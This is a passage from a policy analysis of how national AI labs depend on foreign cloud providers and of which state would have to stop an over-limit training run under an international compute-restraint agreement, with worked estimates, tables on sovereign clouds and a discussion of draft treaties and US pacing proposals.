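Stopping a lab's training on rented machines would be technically no harder than what Microsoft did to the Israeli ministry, but the lab would probably suffer more than Anthropic's customers did. Someone who loses access to one AI model can switch to another within hours, but a lab that loses thousands of connected chips has to find thousands more, and its provider may rent the old ones to someone else before the order ends. Even if the lab got the same machines back with its saved work intact, the delay could set it back. Japan's first GENIAC round bought developers six months on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and an 18-day interruption would have used up a tenth of that.

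An order like the one in June could also hurt a lab by cutting off another company's model that the lab's product relies on, even if the lab's machines were unaffected. Sakana's Fugu, for example, relies on several models from other companies.

These cases give much weaker support to the claim that Washington would stop an allied lab's training run. In June the Commerce Department was reacting to what it saw as an immediate danger from a product already on sale. A model still in training can't yet help anyone attack a computer network, so officials would have less reason to hurry and allied governments would have more time to object. The department also gave its order to an American developer about that developer's own models. To stop Mistral, it would have to order an American company to stop working for a French one, and the French government would probably consider that much more serious.

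Such an order might also never become public, because "is informed" letters, like most cloud contracts, are confidential. None of these four cases involved a training run, but that is weak evidence that no state has ever stopped one.

### The case that the fears are overstated

In February 2026, four months before the order to Anthropic, a British member of parliament asked Microsoft whether Britain should worry about depending on the company. President Trump had just threatened several NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, answered that the company's British data centres were "not on wheels" and that the American government had an interest in continuing to export digital services, which are among America's greatest exports (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

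The point about wheels is weak, because a provider can lock a customer out of a data centre without moving it. The point about self-interest is stronger, because if the United States kept cutting off allies, they would buy elsewhere, and American companies would lose sales that pay for their next data centres and models. Macron, who had no reason to flatter American companies, made a similar argument at the G7, warning that they could lose value if access went on and off like a light.

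The outcome of the June order gives this view some support. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and the government dropped them in exchange for commitments that Anthropic was largely willing to make. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also pledged in 2025 that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government's order to suspend its European cloud operations, including in court, Fortune reported. But unless a judge quickly suspended the order, Microsoft would have to stop serving its customers while it fought the case.

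Fear of losing customers also takes time to have an effect, and it limits repeated cutoffs better than a single one. Officials who believe they face an emergency may accept the lost sales, especially since other companies will bear most of the loss. Customers also need another provider before they can leave, and American companies run most of the AI computing available outside the United States and China.

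There is no good evidence yet on whether the June order has driven anyone away. Five European organisations reserved computing capacity from Mistral two months later, which fits the prediction, but Mistral had already been advertising its independence from American providers for more than a year. Samsung and the other investors who put €3 billion into Mistral in September may have been responding to the order or only to general demand for AI computing.

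The commercial argument would also be weaker if the United States were enforcing a restraint agreement. Customers punish a supplier for being less reliable than its competitors. If the agreement also bound those competitors, a lab cut off by CoreWeave would gain nothing by switching to one of them, and the United States would risk much less business by ordering the cutoff.

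## Whether a lab can carry on without its provider

One test of a national lab's independence is what it could still train and serve if its cloud provider withdrew, and how long it would take to resume. A lab that could resume within a month has little reason to change its plans to suit a foreign government, but one that would lose a year may give way before the provider cuts any service. The answers can differ widely for the models a lab already serves, its current training run and its next one, so each needs a separate assessment.

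### A worked case

The lab in this example is invented. It plans to train a model on 10,000 rented H100 chips for 60 days, and it owns another 3,000 H100s. The run needs:

10,000 chips × 60 days = 600,000 chip-days

At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the provider withdraws before the run starts, the lab's own chips would need:

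600,000 ÷ 3,000 = 200 days

| What happens | Days from planned start to finished model |
|---|---|
| The provider stays | 60 |
| The provider withdraws on day 0, and the lab uses its own chips | 200 |
| The same, but half the lab's chips are busy serving customers | 400 |
| The provider withdraws on day 30, and the lab has a saved copy elsewhere | 130 |
| The same, but the lab has no saved copy | 230 |
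| The provider withdraws on day 0, and the lab moves its run to 10,000 chips elsewhere on day 90 | 123 |

These figures leave out any loss of efficiency. Engineers tune a run to a particular cluster, and if the lab's own chips ran 15 percent slower than planned, 200 days would become 235. The loss might be smaller, because 3,000 chips spend less time exchanging results than 10,000 do.

The lab could also keep to its 60 days and train a smaller model. Its own chips would supply 30 percent of the planned computing, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, still more than TII used for Falcon-180B. So the withdrawal would either delay the lab by 140 days or cut its computing by 70 percent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a pace at which the computing used for leading models doubles every six months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 during a 140-day delay.

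A lab with no chips of its own could finish only by finding chips elsewhere, as in the last row of the table, and it would make no progress while it searched. If it took 90 days to find 10,000 chips, it would finish on day 150.

### Moving the data and rewriting the software

A lab that trains on text can move its data quickly and cheaply. Falcon-180B's 3.5 trillion training tokens would take up about 14 terabytes at four bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in just over three hours, and the transfer would cost about $1,100 at 8 cents a gigabyte, a fairly typical charge for taking data out of an American cloud. Ten petabytes of driving footage would take 93 days over the same connection and cost $500,000 even at 5 cents a gigabyte, so a sudden move would be harder for a company like Turing. Both calculations assume that the provider still lets the lab copy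 its files.

The EU's Data Act makes it easier for a lab to leave its provider in an orderly way. As adopted in 2023, it bans providers from charging customers to switch, starting in January 2027. But the Act was written for customers who choose to leave, and it would not make an American company defy a US sanctions order.

Software takes longer to move. A lab that switches from one provider's Nvidia chips to another's mostly has to adjust its storage and scheduling, but one that has built its training code around Amazon's Trainium has to rewrite the parts that depend on the chip and check that the model still learns properly. Stanford HAI also expects high switching costs and extensive rewrites for anyone moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel. AI coding agents can now do much of that work, though someone still has to test the result on a large cluster.

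If the rewrite took 20 engineers three months at €15,000 a month each, it would cost €900,000. Renting the chips for the 60-day run would cost far more, $33 million to $43 million at the $2.30 to $3 per chip-hour that Inc42 gives as the usual price outside India. The three-month delay would probably hurt the lab more than the expense of the rewrite.

### Chips of its own, or a smaller cloud

A lab can best protect its training by owning and operating its chips. Mistral's chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, could complete the invented lab's run in 17 days if Mistral used them for nothing else.

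Even a lab with enough money can't replace its provider quickly. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), an engineer's survey of the physical limits on AI, notes that air cooling alone stops being practical once a rack draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, which AI racks now commonly do. Ordinary data-centre halls are therefore unsuitable, and grid connections and permits take longer to arrange than chips. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, serving as moderately portable and batch analysis of data as highly portable. These ratings are qualitative, but they fit the worked case, in which the lab's losses come almost entirely from waiting for a suitable cluster.

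Smaller cloud companies already have data centers. In Europe, they include OVHcloud in France, STACKIT in Germany and Nscale in Britain. In Asia, labs could turn to SIAM.AI in Thailand or G42's Core42. By the estimate given earlier, 10,000 H100s would be about 1 percent of what non-American operators have outside the United States and China, but few of these companies would have that many free and connected to one another.

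The operator's nationality still needs checking. CoreWeave markets itself as an alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it is just as American.

### European public computers

The EU pays for a third kind of machine. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) counts 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres that help companies develop AI, and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. The largest AI factory has about 25,000 advanced processors. If each is equal to an H100, the whole machine could complete the invented run in 24 days, or 6.6 percent of its capacity for a year.

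No lab would get the whole machine, though. A tenth of it would be 2,500 chips, fewer than the invented lab already owns. The AI factories offer free support to start-ups and small firms, but Mistral expects $1 billion in annual revenue, far above the EU's usual limit for a small firm.

The planned "gigafactories" would be larger. The Council of the European Union (2025) described them as having more than 100,000 advanced chips each. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 is more modest. It covers four sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000 each, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Together they would have between 220,000 and 600,000 chips, but the smallest might be no larger than today's biggest AI factory.

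Public money covers only part of the cost. Agence Europe reported that each of the four smaller projects can get up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Mistral's loan works out at about $60,000 a chip, and at that rate 25,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion. Private investors would therefore pay for most of each site, and the EU would buy computing time on it. Labs will need to know who operates each site, because the consortia can include cloud companies.

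None of this capacity exists yet. Bids were originally due on 12 November, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. A week before that date, the organisers extended the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two deadlines, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. In July the plan was to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months of signing contracts. Sites with contracts signed in June 2027 would have to be running by December 2028, though the later deadline makes signing by June look optimistic.

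García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that countries outside the United States and China should pool computing even though they can't match either. A modest shared reserve would let them continue critical work after a cut-off and negotiate to regain access, making their dependence reversible. The aim is sensible, but it requires machines that can be freed at short notice. If other users have already booked a public supercomputer for the year, it can take on a cut-off lab only by displacing them, and governments would have to agree before an emergency on who gets priority.

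### Another hyperscaler, and open weights

If a lab has a commercial dispute with its provider, moving to another hyperscaler is probably the quickest solution. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have large clusters and compete for each other's customers. But an American sanctions order would bind all three on the same day, so having accounts with each of them would not protect a lab from the US government.

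Such an order would not apply to a Chinese hyperscaler. But American export rules would make it hard for the company to get advanced Nvidia chips, and a European government that objected to American influence would be unlikely to welcome Chinese influence instead.

If a lab publishes a model's weights, customers can keep running the model even if the lab loses its cloud account. A lab can also serve other developers' open models. Mistral AI (2026) announced in August that its platform would do so, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. This would help Mistral keep customers if its own training were delayed.

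Even with published weights, a lab needs chips to train a new model from scratch, though it needs far fewer if it adapts other developers' models, as AI Singapore does.

| Way out | If the provider withdraws over a commercial dispute | If the US government orders American companies to stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips | Training and serving continue | Training and serving continue; new chips stop | At once, if already installed |
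| Smaller non-American cloud | Works if it has enough free chips | Works until its own chip supply suffers | Weeks to months |
| EU AI factories | Small runs | Small runs | After an application |
| EU gigafactories | Large runs | Large runs, if the operator is not American | Late 2028 or later |
| Another American hyperscaler | Works | Fails | Weeks |
| Open weights | Serving continues | Serving continues on machines outside American control | At once |

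### What "sovereign cloud" offers change

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell clouds they describe as sovereign. Stanford HAI's survey sorts them into three tiers: the hyperscaler operates the first with extra controls, a local partner operates the second, and the third can run without any connection to the hyperscaler. Amazon's European service fits the second tier only loosely, because Amazon owns it.

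| Offer | Who holds the keys | Who employs the staff | Who supplies updates | If the American company had to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | The customer, if it chooses | Microsoft | Microsoft | The service could stop |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | The customer can encrypt its data | Amazon's German subsidiaries, using staff who live in the EU | Amazon | Depends on whether the subsidiaries obeyed their parent |
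| Bleu (Microsoft software) and S3NS (Google software) | The French operator or its customer | The French operator | Microsoft or Google | Could continue for a time without updates |
| Disconnected systems, such as Google Distributed Cloud | The customer | The customer or a local contractor | The American company, by a controlled transfer | Should continue, with ageing software |

A customer of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time, after which Microsoft can't read the stored data. But a lab that controls its keys would still lose access to the chips it runs on if Microsoft closed its account.

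Local ownership does more to keep a service running. The French defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, while the telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini own Bleu. S3NS and Bleu both designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, France's strictest standard for cloud security. An American order to Microsoft would not bind Bleu's French managers directly, though it could stop Microsoft from sending them software. Bleu might then run well for months on the last version it received, until an unrepaired security flaw or an incompatible new chip forced a change.

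Amazon has separated its European cloud from the rest of its network, physically and in software. Stanford HAI considers this cloud's legal protection narrower than that of the partner-operated clouds, because Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries. Germany could forbid the subsidiaries' managers from obeying a shutdown order, but Amazon could replace those managers.

Disconnected systems come closest to passing the withdrawal test, because the provider can't reach them over a network. Their customers are mostly military, intelligence and other security bodies. Stanford HAI reports doubts about how completely some of these systems are cut off, and warns that many European defence agencies may still be exposed. A lab that bought enough disconnected hardware to train on would be in much the same position as one that owned its chips, except that its hardware would run a hyperscaler's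 software.

Governments and regulated companies buy sovereign cloud services mainly to store data and run applications. A lab would need to check how many connected AI chips a sovereign cloud has, since one that is ideal for storing tax records may be useless for a run that needs 10,000 chips.

Stanford HAI found that such offers often rearrange a customer's dependence. That finding is unlikely to reflect a bias against the sellers, because the institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the survey's authors consults for Google. The survey also credits the offers with real benefits, including chips for local developers who had been "at the back of the line".

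Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, are more suspicious. They compare the sellers to the American and British oil companies that obtained exclusive rights in the Middle East in the twentieth century, and worry that private companies will define sovereignty to suit their products. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies say they are bringing one. They suggest that governments measure how much technology a seller actually transfers, which is useful here because the seller's departure does much less damage if the customer's engineers have learned to run the system themselves.

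Amazon and Microsoft have both promised to challenge any order to suspend their services in Europe. In April 2025, Microsoft also committed to arranging for European partners to keep its services running if a court ever forced it to stop, and to storing backup copies of its code in Switzerland for them to use. It offered to write its promise to contest suspension orders into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, but a private lab would have to negotiate a similar clause itself.

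These promises would help in a slow dispute, but they also imply that an American order could reach the services. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The code in Switzerland is the strongest part of the plan, but no one has tested whether a partner could use it to take over a training cluster quickly enough to save a run.

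### Procurement and the EU's cloud bill

Governments can give their labs an alternative to foreign providers by buying from domestic clouds. In the EU, domestic providers hold a small share of the cloud market. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts that share at 15 percent in 2022, down from 29 percent in 2017, and reports no recovery since. Three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70 percent.

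The Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the requirements:

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government | Yes, if it can guarantee the last point |
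| 2 | All staff and equipment in the EU; measures to keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls | Doubtful |
| 3 | European ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries | Only if the Commission approved the United States |
| 4 | European ownership and control without exceptions; effective control of all software | No |

For level 3, the Commission could approve only a country that cannot compel cloud companies to degrade or disrupt their services. American sanctions law allows the government to do this, so approving the United States would be hard to justify. Bleu and S3NS might meet the ownership test for level 3, but their reliance on Microsoft's and Google's software would be a serious obstacle at level 4.

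The levels would not apply to a lab like Mistral when it rents chips for itself. Such a lab might benefit if public contracts helped European clouds grow large enough to rent it a cluster. Public buyers would also have to give some credit for European technology, but the proposal's explanatory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, so a much cheaper American bid could still win.

Two other parts of the Act concern training more directly. Member states would have to set up zones in which data-centre permits take no more than 12 months. The EU would also at least match the public computing time that member states give to selected "frontier AI priority projects", if it has the capacity. Each project must involve at least three member states, so a single company could not simply apply for a reserve cluster.

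The Act is not yet law. In November, members of the European Parliament backed its aim of greater control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still describes it as a proposal and notes that several organisations, mostly foreign, consider it discriminatory. One of them is CCIA, a technology trade association. Peters (2026) wrote a statement for CCIA, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, on the day the proposal appeared.

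By contrast, two critics in Europe, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the bill would probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as a question of information security. Most of the Act would not apply until a year after it entered into force, so even if the EU adopted it in mid-2027, public buyers would not have to follow it until mid-2028.

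### Blocking statutes and orders on the spot

A blocking statute forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's 1996 statute bars European companies from complying with listed American measures and lets those who suffer losses sue for compensation. The Commission last rewrote the list in 2018 to deal with renewed sanctions on Iran. That list covered measures on Iran and Cuba but not controls on AI or chips, though the Commission could add other measures.

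The statute was tested after Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts in 2018 with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute could apply even though no American official had ordered the cut-off, and that Telekom might have to prove it had a reason other than complying with the sanctions. But the court told German judges to consider how much Telekom stood to lose in the United States, where its parent group made about half its revenue, before they forced it to restore the contracts.

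If the Commission listed an American order against a European lab, the statute would bind a cloud company's Swedish subsidiary but not its parent in New Jersey. The subsidiary would face penalties whichever government it obeyed. That could delay a cut-off or make the American government reconsider, but it gives the lab little assurance, because the provider can revoke its credentials in minutes.

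A 1968 French law restricts handing commercial and technical information to foreign authorities. It might help protect a lab's files, but it would not protect the lab's access to chips.

The host state could also take over the data centre. Suppose CoreWeave's head office revoked a lab's access to a cluster in Sweden. The chips would still be there, and with suitable legal powers Sweden could order local staff to replace CoreWeave's control software. Engineers with physical access could probably do this, but the lab might lose several weeks. If the lab were French, France would first have to persuade Sweden to seize an American company's property.

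In September 2025, the Netherlands used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. China then blocked exports of chips from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A state can seize control of a foreign-owned company on its territory, but it needs to be ready for the owner's government to retaliate.

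### American chips and Dutch machines

A lab that has taken all these steps still needs chips. Nearly every European option in the table runs on American-designed chips, and the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the gigafactories, eWeek reported. Stanford HAI lists some attempts to end this dependence, including SiPearl in France, which designs processors, and Rapidus in Japan, which aims to manufacture advanced chips. Neither sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training a large model today.

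After an embargo, a lab's installed chips would slowly wear out. If 5 percent of the invented lab's 3,000 chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would have about 2,570 after three years, and the 200-day run would take 233 days. Obsolescence would do more harm. If the computing used to train leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold in the same three years. The lab could therefore still train roughly the model it can train now, but that model would have long since stopped being competitive.

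Europe's best-known leverage over the United States is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. ASML also has a stake in Mistral's success because it invested €1.3 billion in the lab in 2025. If the United States cut Europe off from chips, the Dutch government could in principle refuse to license exports of ASML's machines and spare parts.

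This would be awkward to use as leverage. The machines go mainly to TSMC in Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, so withholding them would first hurt countries with no part in the dispute. TSMC could keep producing for some time on the machines it has, and when production did fall, Mistral would have fewer chips too. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. So far, the United States has mostly influenced Dutch policy rather than the reverse. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

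China has shown that counter-dependence can work. García-Herrero and Dutta describe how it extended its export controls on rare earths in April and October 2025, eventually requiring licences even for foreign products that contained traces of Chinese material. Weeks after the October controls, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China had both the supply and the authority to withhold it, and was already in open conflict with the United States over trade. France has no authority over ASML's exports, and the Dutch government depends on the United States for much of its defence.

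A Dutch threat to disrupt the world's chip supply might help deter a general embargo on chips for Europe, because an embargo would do enough harm to make the threat believable. It would do little to protect one lab's training run, because nobody in Washington would expect the Netherlands to carry it out over a model in Paris.

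## Which state has to hold back, and what it gives up

Suppose a French lab plans the training run from the worked case above, which uses 10,000 rented H100 chips for 60 days, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The chips are in Sweden and an American company operates them. A restraint agreement limits every training run to 10²⁵ operations, which this run would pass after 29 days. France, Sweden and the United States could each stop the run before then if they had suitable laws. The agreement has to settle which of them must do so, and a state that accepts the duty will want to know what it gets in return.

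### Four places to put the duty

An agreement could place the duty to prevent the run on:

- the lab's home state, which would have to hold its labs to the limit wherever they train;
- the host state, which would have to police every data centre on its territory, whoever the customers are;
- the provider's state, which would have to stop its cloud companies from supplying the computing, wherever the machines are;
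- all three.

These states have different strengths. The home state can make the lab report all its training. This matters if the lab splits its work between several providers, because each provider can count only the operations on its own machines. The host state can send inspectors into the data center. The provider's state can act fastest, because the provider can revoke a lab's credentials in minutes.

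The rules also differ in how easily a lab could escape them. If only host states had the duty, the lab could move its training run to a country outside the agreement, perhaps within weeks. If only providers' states had it, the lab would need an operator from another country, or its own chips, which could take months or years. If only the home state had it, the lab would have to move its headquarters, and a French lab that became Swedish might lose the public contracts and political support it gets for being French. It would be easier to train through a Swedish subsidiary, but the agreement could prevent that by basing a lab's nationality on its ultimate parent, as American export rules do with Chinese companies.

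If all three states had a duty, the lab would have to escape all of them at once. But three governments would collect reports on the same run, might count its operations differently, and might each leave the hard work to the others. Dividing the tasks would help. The home state could approve runs and add up each lab's total, the provider's state could make operators keep records and cut off violators, and the host state could let inspectors in.

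### What the drafts choose

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the French example, and monitor those above 10²².

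Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV forbids it to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training limit. "Borders" clearly points to the host state. Under the nationality principle, "jurisdiction" could also cover a French lab working abroad or an American operator in Sweden. But the draft's 20 definitions do not include "jurisdiction", so France and the United States could each argue that the training run was the other's responsibility.

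It is easier to tell which state owes the duties on chips. Each party must register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit, which in practice the host state would have to do. Another article forbids parties to help with banned research, including by "hosting" it or providing chips. That would bind both the host state and the provider's state, but it concerns research into better training methods and chips, while Article IV covers the size of a training run. On the whole, the draft comes closest to placing a duty on all three states, though a lawyer for any of them could argue otherwise.

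Older treaties have more exact wording. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies inspections to a country's peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to individuals, not companies. If an AI agreement copied that clause, the United States would have to prosecute an American engineer who ran a forbidden job in Falun, but its duty regarding the engineer's employer would be less clear. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, took some of its principles from these two treaties.

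Proposals that begin with American or allied companies leave some of the same questions open. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments control when AI above a given capability is "developed within a given jurisdiction", starting with the United States. That phrase doesn't make clear where a model is developed if French engineers work on it in Paris using American-run machines in Sweden. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on "Frontier AI companies within democratic countries" to agree on limits with their governments' support, and on those governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His wording is based on the developer's location, which suggests a duty on the home state.

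MIRI's draft would also let the United States and China each block training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, wherever the lab trains. Such a run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the 3,000 H200s that Mistral used for Large 3 would pass 10²² operations in less than two and a half hours and 10²⁴ in about ten days. Nearly every serious Mistral training run would therefore be either banned or dependent on approval from both Washington and Beijing.

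At first, France would have no vote on any of this, because only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the coalition. Scher and colleagues expect permanent members of the UN Security Council, such as France, to join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they leave room for these states to negotiate a seat.

### Who has to stop the French lab

A gap in the table means that no signatory has to act, so the run can go ahead without anyone breaking the agreement.

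| Who has signed | Signatories able to stop the run | Duty on home state | Duty on host state | Duty on provider's state | Duty on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | United States | Gap | Gap | United States bound | United States bound |
| Only France | France | France bound | Gap | Gap | France bound |
| France and the United States | Both | France bound | Gap | United States bound | Double duty |
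| Every state except Sweden | France and the United States | France bound | Gap | United States bound | Double duty |

Sweden could stop the run in every row, but it has not promised to. A rule that puts the duty on the host state therefore fails in every case, even when every other country has signed. If Sweden were the only signatory, that rule would work in every case and the other two single-state rules would fail.

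When only the United States has signed, a duty on the provider's state binds the French lab without France's consent, though the United States would first need a new rule for its operators. MIRI's draft would have a similar effect. According to its notes, labs from countries outside the coalition could still rent chips inside it, but inspectors would monitor those chips and apply the training limit to everyone using them. The notes also describe a stricter option, in which the coalition would stop outsiders from renting chips at all.

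If only France has signed, it must stop its own lab, but the American operator can rent the same 10,000 chips to a German lab the next day. France loses a model, and the amount of dangerous training worldwide may not fall. A duty on home states works well only if most countries with capable labs have signed.

The last two rows of the table look the same, but the lab's options differ. Suppose the duty falls on the provider's state. If only France and the United States have signed, the lab can look for a German or British operator. If everyone but Sweden has signed, it has to find a Swedish one. None of the four rules would cover a Swedish lab using Swedish-run machines in Sweden. The other states would have to rely on controlling its supply of chips, though chips already in Sweden would keep working. MIRI's draft would normally bar chip sales to countries outside the coalition, and it would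 require members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development there.

### Microsoft in Mistral's data centre

The July 2026 agreement between Microsoft and Mistral could reverse these roles. If Microsoft used its share of the capacity to train a model at one of Mistral's French sites, the United States would be the developer's home state, and France would be both the host state and the provider's state.

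| Who has signed | Duty on home state | Duty on host state | Duty on provider's state | Duty on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | United States bound | Gap | Gap | United States bound |
| Only France | Gap | France bound | France bound | France bound |
| Both | United States bound | France bound | France bound | Double duty |

This assumes that Mistral's staff would run the machines. If Microsoft's staff ran them, the United States would become the provider's state too, and France would be only the host.

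The first row shows a risk in any agreement that relies on host states. If the United States signed and France did not, American labs could move their largest runs to France without breaking any promise. Mistral would earn money by renting them the machines, which would give France a commercial reason to stay out. A duty on the home state would remove that reason, because Microsoft would have to obey the limit in France too.

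France's power to refuse Microsoft is also much weaker than the American power to refuse a French lab. If France blocked a run, Microsoft could probably move it to its own machines within weeks, whereas the French lab has far fewer chips to fall back on.

### Whether Amodei's plan covers foreign labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

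Under these principles the government could stop a model before its developer finished training it. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) compares this power to a licence to train. The power goes further than the bill Anthropic was privately proposing to lawmakers in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), that bill would have let the government block only a model's release or use, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

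All five principles apply to companies that develop frontier models. Google, which also runs a cloud business, would have to comply because it develops Gemini, but the principles include no separate duty to police customers who train models on its machines. An American law modeled on them would therefore not automatically cover a French lab that rents from CoreWeave. Congress could extend the law to anyone who trains on an American company's machines, or to foreign labs that sell their models in the United States, much as the EU's AI Act covers American labs that sell in Europe.

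Amodei seems to expect other countries to regulate their own labs. Parekh reports that he intends the principles for laws outside the United States too. For China, he relies on other measures. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ones Amodei supports for that purpose.

His choice of limit also makes the plan harder to enforce through cloud companies. In September he had suggested either capping the computing used for capabilities research or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards, and he now prefers the second. A cloud company can count a customer's operations, but it normally can't test whether the customer's model could help someone build a weapon. An agency would have to do the testing with the lab's cooperation, and the lab's home state is in the best position to compel that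 cooperation. An agreement that limits capability therefore needs the home state's signature more than one that limits operations.

If the United States adopted the plan alone, American labs would face restrictions that foreign customers of the same cloud would not. Amodei wants the law to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. A French lab could skip the legal wait. For now, this would make little difference to the frontier because no national lab is close to it.

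Slower progress in the United States would also slow some foreign labs. Lifland and colleagues make this argument about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. It should apply too to labs such as AI Singapore and Sakana, which have built on models that American companies published.

### What each state forgoes

How much a state forgoes depends on what it could have developed alone. In Clancy and Naugle's model (*AI Sovereignty*, 2026), a country's AI industry grows until it reaches the limits of its own chips, power, water and skilled workers. Foreign suppliers let it grow further, up to a higher limit that neither they nor the country can overcome. Clancy and Naugle compare relying on foreign infrastructure to using aircraft carriers on loan, which the owner can take back.

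One proposed measure of sovereignty divides the computing a country controls itself by all the computing it uses. The French lab owns 3,000 H100s and rents 10,000, so its score would be 0.23. Despite this low score, France could have the planned model without any foreign operator, because the lab's own chips would pass the 10²⁵ limit in about 98 days and complete the run in 200. Renting only delivers the model 140 days sooner.

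If the lab owned 300 chips, the same run would take 2,000 days, or more than five years, and no sensible lab would start it. France would then be promising to give up something that only foreign computing made possible. The sovereignty score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because the difference depends on whether the lab's own chips can reach the limit in a useful time.

The level of the limit matters just as much. The table shows how long two real groups of chips would take to reach different limits if each worked on a single run at 40 percent of its rated speed.

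| Limit in operations | Mistral's 13,800 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel | The 4,096 chips India allocated to Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft) | 20 hours | 7 days |
| 10²⁵ | 8 days | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁶ | 12 weeks | 2 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (about what Grok 4 took) | 14 months | 10 years |

If France and India signed an agreement with a limit of 10²⁵, both would give up models that their labs could train on domestically operated machines. At 10²⁶, France would still make a real sacrifice, but India would give up very little because Sarvam had its chips for only six months. At 5 × 10²⁶, France would mostly give up models it could train only later, once Mistral has the larger data centres it plans.

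The United Arab Emirates had a weaker claim to the computing power TII used to train Falcon-180B, because the machines belonged to Amazon. The run used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times MIRI's limit, but Amazon could have refused to host it. Unless TII could have found enough machines elsewhere, a promise by the Emirates not to train such a model would mostly have given up an ability that depended on Amazon's consent.

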